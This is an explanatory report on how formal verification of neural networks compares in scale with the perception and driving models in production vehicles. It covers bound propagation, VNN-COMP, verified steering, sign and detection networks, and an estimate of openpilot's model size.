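# How far verified neural networks are from the perception models in production vehicles

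## How is a neural network verified, and how is its size measured?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, and most of its techniques date from 2017 or later. Road vehicles are an obvious application because driver-assistance systems and robotaxis rely on neural networks to extract information from camera images, such as the outline of a pedestrian or the course of a lane. A network that handles a million test images correctly may still fail on the next one. How far verification is from covering these networks depends largely on their size, which can be measured in several ways.

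A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants (biases) and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A unit that computes one of these values is called a neuron. In an image network, the first list holds the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and the last holds the answer, such as one score per type of traffic sign.

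### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, a review of the annual contest between verification tools, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) state it as an implication: if an input x meets the condition φ, then N(x) must meet the condition ψ. The most common example is robustness. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the permitted inputs are all images in which no value differs from the original by more than a small number ε, and the correct class must keep the highest score. Other properties cover ranges of inputs instead of the variations on one image. For example, the properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision, are defined over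 ranges of the five numbers that describe the aircraft's state.

A verification tool proves the property (verified), finds a permitted input that breaks it (falsified), or stops or runs out of time without an answer (unsolved). The competition's files state the conditions for a counterexample rather than the property itself, so its results list a verified property as "unsat", meaning that no input meets those conditions, and a falsified one as "sat".

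Testing can find counterexamples but cannot prove that a property holds. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. If each value may go down one step, go up one step or stay the same, there are 3^2,700 permitted images, a number with 1,289 digits, and no test campaign can sample more than a tiny fraction of them. An attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, finds failures much faster than random sampling does. But as Brix and colleagues point out, an attack that finds no failure does not imply that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exists for this reason. It contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a tool that claims a proof where one was planted must be wrong.

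### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper. Let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

and take the input (1, 0.5), where y = 0.5. The property is that y stays above −0.1 for every input in which x₁ and x₂ each lie within ε of that point.

With ε = 0.1, x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, which gives 0.3, and largest when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.4, which gives 0.7. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 2 lies between −0.7 and −0.3. The first ReLU therefore leaves its input unchanged, the second outputs zero, and y lies between 0.3 and 0.7. These few sums prove the bounds on y for all of the infinitely many points in the square.

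The method is bound propagation, which in its simplest form uses intervals. Starting from the permitted inputs, the tool computes a lower and an upper limit on every value in each layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the general rule for finding the lower limit of a weighted sum, which is to use the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative one. The tool then applies the ReLU to both limits. The whole pass takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

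With ε = 0.4, the same procedure is inconclusive. x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9, so x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.3, 1.3] and x₁ + x₂ − 2 in [−1.3, 0.3]. After the ReLUs these become [0, 1.3] and [0, 0.3], so the computed range for y is [−0.3, 1.3]. The lower limit is below −0.1, so there is no proof, but there is no counterexample either. For y to equal −0.3, the second neuron would have to output 0.3 while the first outputs zero, but the second reaches 0.3 only at the corner (1.4, 0.9), where the first outputs 0.5. The interval calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same two inputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) illustrates this "dependency problem" with a toy steering network, for which interval bounds allow an angle of up to 22, above the safe limit of 20.

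Linear bounds recover part of the lost information. For each neuron, the tool keeps two linear functions of the inputs, one below the neuron's value and one above it, instead of two numbers. ReLU bends at zero, so no single line matches it on both sides, and the tool has to choose which line to use. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) explains that any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 never rises above ReLU(z), and that a method named α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds. In the example, a slope of 0 for the first neuron gives y ≥ −0.3, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives −0.45, which is worse. The best slope, 0.1875, gives about −0.21, which is tighter but still short of −0.1.

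Two unstable neurons cause the trouble. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a ReLU as active if its input is positive for every permitted network input, inactive if its input is never positive, and unstable if the bounds leave both possibilities open. Active and inactive neurons are easy to handle because each behaves as a linear function. Intervals are enough at ε = 0.1, where the first neuron is active and the second inactive, but at ε = 0.4 both are unstable.

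The way out is to split the problem on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 2. Where it is zero or negative, the second neuron outputs zero, so y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is never below zero. Where it is zero or positive, x₁ must be at least 1.1, since x₂ is at most 0.9. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, the first neuron is active as well, and the formula collapses:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 2) = 2 − 2x₂ ≥ 0.2

In both cases y stays above −0.1, and together the cases cover the whole square, so the property holds. Even after the split, plain intervals would have narrowly failed to prove the property, because in the second case they give only y ≥ 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the property requires y > −0.1.

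This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool bounds the output and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. The choice of which neuron to split first affects how many splits are needed. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ settles the negative side, but interval bounds leave the positive side at −0.3, so a second split is needed. Davis and colleagues had two existing verifiers simulate several candidate splits before choosing one, and the verifiers solved up to 57% more instances. A tool can also split the range of an input, for example by halving the range of x₂. That works with two inputs, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that it is inefficient when the input has many dimensions, as images do, and that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient. Splitting ReLUs also reaches an answer eventually,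 because a network with every neuron fixed is linear, although the number of cases can double with each split.

### What "size" means

A network's parameter count, the number of weights and biases that training sets, is the usual measure of its size but a poor guide to how much work a verifier has to do. The typical layer of an image network is a convolution, which slides a small window of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If a convolution with a 3×3 window turns the three colour channels into 64 new channels, each new channel needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one bias, so the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters whatever the size of the image. The number of outputs, however, grows with the image. If the layer keeps the image's width and height, it produces 64 values per pixel, which is 3.2 million values for a 224×224 image and 78.6 million for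 a 1280×960 image.

A verifier needs bounds on these values, which are called activations. Each one that feeds a ReLU may be an unstable neuron. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), a study of how to enlarge image networks, makes a related point about ordinary computation. The number of parameters in a convolution does not depend on resolution, so it does not fully reflect a network's capacity or running time.

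Parameter count can also overstate how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the first three competitions. About 103 million of them are in a single layer, which connects 25,088 inputs to only 4,096 activations. A modern convolutional network with a tenth of the parameters and a larger input image can require much more work from a verifier.

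Input resolution is the width and height of the image that the network receives after any cropping or resizing, and it can be far lower than the camera's resolution. Effective input dimension is the number of input values that the property lets vary, and it can be small even for a large network. The VGGNet-16 properties in VNN-COMP range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. In another benchmark, cGAN, the network first generates a picture of a vehicle ahead and then estimates the distance to it. Ladner and colleagues give its size as up to 68 million parameters, but only five input values vary: one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A proof about this network therefore covers a five-dimensional family of synthetic pictures, a much smaller set than all small changes to a photograph.

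The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that a robustness property allows in each varied value, so interpreting it requires knowing the scale of those values. On images whose values run from 0 to 1, the common choice of 1/255 is one brightness step of an 8-bit picture, far less than the change that rain, glare or dirt on a lens would cause. The radius also affects how hard verification is. In the worked example, the same two neurons were trivial at 0.1 but needed a split at 0.4.

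### Task and strength of guarantee

Two networks of equal size can perform different tasks. A classifier assigns one label to a picture, and its robustness is easy to state. A detector has to find every object in a scene and draw a box around each. Even the cut-down detector in the VNN-COMP benchmark named Yolo outputs 125 × 13 × 13 numbers, or 21,125. The property to be verified requires at least one box to keep predicting the right object with enough confidence, but does not cover false alarms or other objects in the picture. In 2023 Brix and colleagues listed detection and image segmentation (labelling each pixel) among the tasks that had few established verification approaches.

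The strongest guarantee is a proof from a sound verifier, a tool that never reports a property as proved when it is false. In practice these proofs nearly always need a qualification, because they usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. LeCates and Wu write that their tool's guarantees, like those of the leading tools, hold only up to rounding error. Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the tools in the first three competitions were sound when rounding is taken into account. An exception in 2026 is PyRAT, which its developers describe as sound under rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

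A probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a proof because it allows rare failures, which are the ones that matter in a safety case. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can run a network on samples from the permitted set and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to derive limits that hold with a stated probability. Its developers say that this scales better to large networks and inputs. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, estimates the range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer calls the resulting "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound. The competition's scoring rules treat such answers the same as proofs.

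A robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and nearly all such proofs concern the network alone. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes this open-loop verification from closed-loop verification, which covers a network steering a system whose motion changes the network's next input. "The car never leaves its lane" is a closed-loop property. According to the paper, the best solvers for such properties do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of autonomous systems.

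### The rules of VNN-COMP

Much of the public evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. On the 2025 website, the organisers welcome proposals from anyone who can publicly share networks and properties to check. This requirement excludes any carmaker that keeps its networks secret. According to the 2026 website, proposers supply the networks and properties in standard file formats, along with a way to generate new instances from a random seed.

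The teams that enter tools then vote on the proposed benchmarks. Those chosen by at least half the teams go into the regular track, and any others with at least one vote go into the extended track. Tools earn points in both tracks. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid tasks so hard that no tool solves any instance, or so easy that every tool solves them all. The benchmarks therefore tend to be close to the limit of what current tools can do, so a rise in their size is evidence of progress in verification, but it doesn't show how large the networks in use are.

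The time limits of all the instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers reaches this limit with 45 instances of 480 seconds each, though the 2026 statistics show two benchmarks above it, at 15 and 11.5 hours. The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team picks the type that suits its tool. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with one A10G graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and the other three used one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. This is modest equipment compared with what companies use to train driving models. Tools have only minutes per instance on these machines, so more time or a bigger machine might settle some of the instances left unsolved in VNN-COMP.

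A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unsolved instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it, though the result can still be disputed when the output is very close to the limit. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Speed within the time limit earns no bonus. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the same budget, machines and points for the year before, so the two editions are reasonably comparable on the benchmarks they share.

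### What counts as a production model

This report compares verified networks with production models, meaning the networks that run in vehicles customers drive or ride in. These include the networks in robotaxis that carry paying passengers and in driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise. A network in a test car doesn't count, even if a carmaker built it, nor does a larger model that a company keeps in its data centre to train or check the one in the car.

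In older designs, perception is separate from planning. One or more networks find vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and signs in the camera images, and separate software predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. A verified detector can then be compared with the detector in the car. In an end-to-end driving model, a single network learns to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands, so there is no clear boundary between perception and planning. The network may also output lane lines or nearby vehicles, but the path need not depend on those outputs.

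The parameters of an end-to-end model serve both perception and planning and can't be cleanly divided between them, so the total overstates the size of the part that recognises things. The property to verify also changes when the model's only output is a path. For a detector, one can require that the pedestrian's box stay in place under small changes to the image. For a path, one can require, for example, that it shift by no more than 20 centimetres, but somebody first has to decide which shifts are safe.

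## Which driving networks have researchers verified outside the competition?

Outside VNN-COMP, researchers have proved properties of traffic-sign classifiers, small steering networks and simplified object detectors. The largest steering network has about 100,000 ReLUs. Researchers have so far obtained only probabilistic guarantees for networks that label every pixel of a full-size street image. None of this work covers an unmodified network from a production vehicle. The closest attempt, from 2019, covers the last layers of a network that Audi developed.

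### Steering

The newest proofs concern steering. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and the two highway networks take an image of only 84×28 pixels.

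The property limits how much poor visibility can change the steering. At many positions along the route, the simulator renders two pictures from the same camera position, one clear and one with reduced visibility, such as fog. The permitted inputs are all blends of the two, from no fog to full fog. Only the amount of fog therefore varies at each position, although a highway picture has 7,056 values. The verifier bounds the change in steering over all blends, averages it along the lap and compares the result with a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees. A steering error of that size would take the car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

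The study has twelve combinations of network, road and condition, excluding clear conditions, where there is nothing to prove. The verifier proved the property in five of them, taking a few minutes on a graphics processor for each. The car stayed in its lane in all five in the simulator. It also stayed in its lane in two cases without a proof, both with the arterial network trained in all conditions, once in fog and once at night. The property is false in these two cases. It lets the fog change strength from one position to the next, which does not happen in any simulated drive, and Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of strengths that exceed the tolerance.

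The steering bound predicts actual driving less well than this agreement suggests. On the arterial, the network with clear-weather training left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, although its average steering change at full strength was only 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun. The paper attributes both failures to intermediate strengths, such as 41% fog, where the change exceeds the tolerance. But the car drove the failed laps at full strength, so a weakness at 41% cannot explain them. A more likely reason is that the bound covers pictures from fixed positions on the route, and a car that has begun to drift has a different view.

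Earlier work used DAVE-2, Nvidia's steering network, whose design is also known as PilotNet. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) restructured and retrained DAVE-2 and a drone network, DroNet, so that existing verifiers could handle them. The paper posed ten properties for DAVE-2, following a procedure from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). Each required the steering angle to stay within a target range when no pixel value changed by more than 2. DroNet, which takes a 200×200 greyscale image, had ten steering properties with a margin of 10 degrees and ten properties on the predicted probability of a collision.

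Some more recent work on end-to-end driving offers probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi and Rossi, 2025) presents a framework that does this for image changes too small for people to notice.

### The closest attempt on a carmaker's network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) analysed an Audi network that computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. They describe it as a "hot standby", a backup that runs alongside the main system. They don't report its use in customers' cars, its size, or the run time of the analysis.

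One property the researchers wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixel values, so they trained a second network to recognise such images from the values in a late layer of the first. They then verified only the layers after that one, starting from the range of values it had produced on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway.

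The proof succeeded, but it depends on two assumptions. The network's values during driving must stay within the range from the training images, so a monitor has to check them and raise a warning if they leave it. The second network must also recognise every right-hand bend, because the proof does not cover any that it misses. Even under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues could not prove a more useful property, that the network never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend. They suspected that the fault lay with the network rather than the method. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contained that information.

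For lane lines, the nearest equivalent is a check during driving. In *Certified Control* (2021), the perception system sends each image and its proposed lane lines to a separate monitor. The monitor accepts the lines if their geometry is plausible (for example, roughly parallel) and they match markings in the image. This check can catch a wrong answer during driving, but it does not prove anything about the network beforehand.

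### Traffic signs

Sign classifiers are the easiest road-scene networks to verify. Most work on verifying them uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the traffic-sign classifiers used in VNN-COMP give the same answer when the camera moves. Because a sign is flat, a formula can calculate how it looks from any nearby viewpoint. The researchers used 100 images and six movements: rotations of up to 5 degrees about each of three axes and shifts of up to 1 metre along each. The verifier did not prove robustness for any image under any movement. It timed out in 178 cases and took an average of about an hour and a half (5,324 seconds) on a laptop. The same method proved a handwritten-digit network robust on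 5% to 73% of images, depending on the movement, and took about 8 seconds.

Durand and colleagues see the result as evidence that these sign networks are fragile. That is plausible, but a verifier can fail to prove a network robust even when no counterexample exists. The method replaces exact pixel values with upper and lower bounds, so the proof also has to cover pictures that no camera position could produce. The verifier timed out on many of the images, so it is still unknown whether the networks are robust on them.

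With much smaller networks, verifiers can prove or disprove robustness in nearly every case. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) verified fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, for digits and signs, against a patch that covers part of the image. For the medium sign network, which has 343 ReLUs, the tool checked 21 images with a 2×2 patch whose pixels could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It proved 13 images robust for every position of the patch and found counterexamples for the other eight. With a 5×5 patch and changes of up to 0.40, it proved only two robust. The proofs took 104 to 169 seconds on average, depending on the patch.

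These networks are of little use for reading signs. *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) notes that Guo and colleagues trained them on subsets of GTSRB and did not report their accuracy. Postovan and Erașcu also found that fully connected layers learn the features of signs poorly. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) searched a GTSRB network for misclassified images and published examples, although Postovan and Erașcu consider *OccRob* the only verification paper before theirs to use traffic signs.

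Newer work uses convolutional networks that read traffic signs, but these are still fairly small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one with a 32×32 input, two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The layer sizes imply 272,907 parameters, 96% of them in a single layer, and 24,704 ReLUs. The paper's guarantees are about circuits, the parts of a network that account for its behaviour, so they don't directly show whether the network reads signs correctly.

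### Object detection

For a detector, a proof also has to bound how far a box can move. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 10×10-pixel box moves 2 pixels sideways, the old and new boxes share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.67.

*IoUCert* (2026) computes bounds on this measure for anchor-based detectors, which predict boxes by adjusting a set of template boxes. It covers only the position of the box in images with a single object. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) used interval arithmetic to bound IoU for a runway detector and for handwritten digits, but not for road scenes. *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, by Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), also extended verification from classifiers to detectors. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making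 detectors more robust, shows the state of this work in July 2026. It concludes that formal verification is "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

Luo, Ma and Han (2023) found hardly any verification benchmarks for detection or segmentation in driving, and set out to provide some in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*.

Probabilistic methods can handle larger detectors. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, also from 2026, aims to show that an object does not disappear from a detector's results when the image changes randomly. It estimates the range of the detector's outputs under these changes, then verifies non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, for every output in that range. The method scales to practical versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The verification is a formal proof, but the estimated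 range is probabilistic, so the overall guarantee is too.

Some projects use "formally verify" to mean testing. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023), on automated valet parking, uses the phrase for a method called SafeOD. SafeOD scores the safety of a 3D detector on simulated images, using the overlap and distance between predicted and true boxes.

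### Segmentation and lidar

The largest road-scene networks with any formal guarantee are segmentation networks, and the guarantee is probabilistic. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) analysed BiSeNet (12.5 million parameters, 960×720 input) on street scenes from the CamVid dataset and HRNetV2 (65.9 million parameters, 2048×1024 input) on the Cityscapes dataset. One kind of perturbation darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, and another slightly changed the whole CamVid image.

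The method calibrates its bounds for BiSeNet by running the network on 8,000 random perturbations. The bounds then hold, with 99.7% confidence, for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn in the same way. The analysis took 18.3 minutes on average. For HRNetV2, the method used 921 samples and took 3.5 minutes, but the coverage fell to 99%.

Hashemi and colleagues state that deterministic verifiers do not scale to segmentation networks. An earlier version of their method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and computed exact bounds for the small network with the NNV tool. On the larger perturbations in the new study, NNV ran out of time or memory even on this small network.

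Lidar research also has proofs for small problems and weaker evidence for realistic ones. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) proved that networks' outputs stay the same when a cloud of 3D points is rotated, sheared, twisted or tapered. Those networks classify a single object or label its parts, whereas a car's lidar network has to find objects in a whole street. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers lidar perception and control together, but on a tenth-scale racing car and with probabilistic bounds on the perception error. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested current 3D detectors with attacks rather than proofs, and found low robustness even for objects close to the car. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022)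 verifies an obstacle detector that does not use a neural network.

### Sizes and guarantees compared

The table lists the main works, newest first.

| Work | Task | Network and input | Property | Guarantee and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalan and colleagues, 2026 | Steering in CARLA | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs; 84×28 on the highway | Average steering changes by at most 0.84° in fog, night or low sun of any strength | Proof in 5 of 12 cases; a few minutes each |
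| Durand and colleagues, 2026 | Signs (GTSRB) | The competition's sign networks | Same class when the camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to 1 m | No proofs on 100 images; 178 timeouts; 5,324 s on average |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026 | Signs (GTSRB) | 272,907 parameters; 32×32 | Circuits account for the network's behaviour | Proof |
| *IoUCert*, 2026 | Detection of one object | Anchor-based detectors | Box keeps enough overlap | Proof |
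| *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, 2026 | Detection | Practical YOLO models | Object does not disappear | Probabilistic |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2025 | Segmentation (CamVid, Cityscapes) | 12.5 million parameters at 960×720; 65.9 million at 2048×1024 | Pixels keep their labels under noise or darkening | Probabilistic; 18.3 and 3.5 minutes on average |
| *Statistical-Symbolic Verification*, 2025 | Lidar perception and control | Tenth-scale racing car | Car stays safe despite perception errors | Probabilistic |
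| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Runway detection, digits | Detectors for these two tasks | Box keeps enough overlap | Proof |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | Signs (part of GTSRB) | 343 ReLUs, fully connected | Same class when a 2×2 or 5×5 patch changes by 0.05 to 0.40 | Proof for 2 to 13 of 21 images; 104 to 169 s per proof |
| *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, 2021 | Classifying 3D objects and their parts | Point-cloud networks | Same answer after rotation, shearing, twisting or tapering | Proof |
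| Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | Next waypoint (A9 motorway) | Last layers of an Audi network | Never far left when the road bends right | Proof that depends on a monitor in the car |
| *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, 2019 | Steering, collision warning | Restructured DAVE-2 and DroNet; 200×200 for DroNet | Output stays in range when pixel values change by at most 2 | Proofs attempted for 30 properties |

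### What researchers shrank or replaced

Almost every proof in the table required a network designed or altered for verification. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports on one such attempt and still calls designing verification-friendly driving networks an open problem.

The most visible simplification is the low resolution of the input images. The simulated camera in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues produces 640×480 images, but after cropping and shrinking, the highway networks receive less than 1% of that number of pixels. The competition's cut-down YOLO detector takes a 52×52 image.

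Researchers also replace the network itself. Ghalan and colleagues first trained a larger network modelled on PilotNet, with a 200×66 input and about 107,000 ReLUs. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it and verified only those. The smallest has a twentieth of the ReLUs. The largest has almost as many as the original, because the arterial road required a bigger image and more neurons, but it has five layers instead of nine. When they compared networks with equal numbers of neurons, extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider, so a deep network can be harder to verify than a shallow one of the same size. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's detector also has a much smaller backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) than the original YOLOv2.

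Binarizing a network, which restricts its weights or activations to +1 and −1, can reduce its accuracy. Postovan and Erașcu designed binarized traffic-sign networks with roughly 100,000 to 2 million parameters, partly to make verification easier. Their best one, with 1.8 million parameters and a 64×64 input, classifies 96.45% of the German test signs correctly. A much larger conventional system from 2012, which combines 25 networks, reaches 99.46%, so the binarized network makes between six and seven times as many errors. Some ways of reducing the number of parameters lower accuracy far more. In one small design, adding pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions, cut the parameters from 2 million to 108,000, but accuracy fell from 78% to 5%. Adding a normalisation layer raised accuracy only to 51%.

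The verified networks also perform narrower tasks than production models do. The CARLA networks control only the steering, and the study excluded the arterial's two intersections. It also excluded rain, because the simulator draws rain with random variation that a blend of two images cannot represent. Detection proofs often assume a single object and stop before non-maximum suppression, so they do not cover the final list of objects that the planning software would receive.

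## How large is openpilot, a driving model anyone can download?

In mid-2026, the driving model in openpilot had roughly 33 million parameters, and a new version for more powerful hardware has 1 billion. Openpilot is driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. It runs on a small device that owners mount on the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. Comma.ai says more than 30,000 cars have one of its devices, so the network is a production model even though no carmaker installs it. The company publishes its trained networks along with the code.

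### The networks in the current series

Openpilot's 0.11 series began on 17 March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, a set of unsigned technical notes. A companion set, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), lists three networks in the software. A vision network turns road images into 1,024 numbers. A policy network takes these numbers from the last two seconds and computes how the car should steer and accelerate. The third network monitors the driver. All three are stored in ONNX, the format VNN-COMP also uses.

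The figure of 33 million comes from comma.ai's August 2026 announcement of the 1-billion-parameter model. The company said the new model has 30 times as many parameters as the latest one for the device, which puts the device model at about 33 million. Both 1 billion and 30 are round numbers, so the true count could be anywhere from about 27 to 42 million. The announcement does not give separate counts for vision and policy.

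File size offers a check on this estimate. At four bytes each in 32-bit format, 33.3 million parameters take up about 133 MB, and at two bytes each in 16-bit format, about 67 MB. The files would be slightly larger because they also describe how the layers connect. Comma.ai's announcement gives neither the file size nor the numeric format, so the estimate is based only on the ratio.

| Feature | Model for the device, 0.11 series | Basis |
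|---|---|---|
| Networks | Vision, policy, driver monitoring | *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* |
| Parameters (vision and policy) | About 33 million | Computed from comma.ai's ratio |
| File size (vision and policy) | About 67 MB at 16 bits or 133 MB at 32 bits | Computed from the parameter estimate |
| Road cameras | Two, one narrow and one wide | Documented by comma.ai |
| Image from each road camera | 256×128 pixels, three channels | *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* |
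| Past images | Two seconds at 5 per second, or 10 frames | Documented by comma.ai |
| Driving outputs | Curvature and acceleration | *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* |
| Other road outputs | Lane lines, road edges, vehicles ahead | Documented by comma.ai |
| Driver camera | 1440×960 pixels, brightness only; 84 outputs | *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* |
| Chip | Qualcomm Snapdragon 845 with an Adreno 630 graphics processor | *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* |

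The input resolution is the least certain entry. Comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, give 3×128×256 as the size of the pictures in its driving simulator, and the third-party notes may have copied the figure from there. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a different layout in an older version, which converted each 512×256 colour image to YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour. The brightness values filled four channels of 256×128, and the colour values, stored at half the width and height, filled two more. The paper calls the format YUV-422, but six channels fit only the more compact YUV 4:2:0. The network received two consecutive frames, or 12 × 128 × 256 = 393,216 values.

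If the newer size is right, the two road cameras together supply 2 × 3 × 128 × 256 = 196,608 values at each step. If each camera still supplies two frames in the old layout, the total is 786,432. Either way, the images are small. A 256×128 image has fewer pixels than VGGNet-16's 224×224 input. The driver camera's image has 1.4 million values, more than the road input in either case.

Owners mount the device in slightly different positions, so the software estimates the cameras' angles and warps each image to look as if it came from a standard position before passing it to the network. Chen and colleagues observe that this step also crops away most of the outer part of the view. A robustness property on the network's input therefore covers changes to the warped image, but not errors in the estimated angles unless someone models the warping too.

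### Growth since 2019

Comma.ai's early release notes contain little information about the network's size. The entry for version 0.5.12 of May 2019 in *RELEASES.md* (2019) covers steering control, power use and newly supported cars, but not the network. The 2022 analysis by Chen and colleagues has enough detail to estimate the size. At that time, a single network, Supercombo, handled the whole road scene. Its main part was EfficientNet-B2, an image network with 9.2 million parameters, followed by a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries information from one frame to the next, and several output layers that produced 6,609 numbers.

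Chen and colleagues could not obtain comma.ai's training data, so they built and trained a similar network of their own. Its layer sizes give the following sum for Supercombo:

- EfficientNet-B2: 9.2 million
- a 3×3 convolution from 1,408 channels to 32: 9 × 1,408 × 32 ≈ 0.4 million
- a GRU with 1,024 inputs and 512 memory values: 3 × 512 × (1,024 + 512) ≈ 2.4 million
- a single output layer from 512 values to 6,609: 512 × 6,609 ≈ 3.4 million

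The total is about 15 million. The last item is the least certain, because Supercombo had several output layers and their sizes may add up differently. Still, the comparison suggests that the on-device model only about doubled in size between 2022 and 2026.

The hardware explains much of this slow growth. Comma.ai says that for ten years its models have had to run on about 10 watts of computing power. They also have to be fast enough for the software to process 20 frames a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. When the company added the wide camera in 2022, the larger network used nearly half a watt more, which engineers offset with savings elsewhere.

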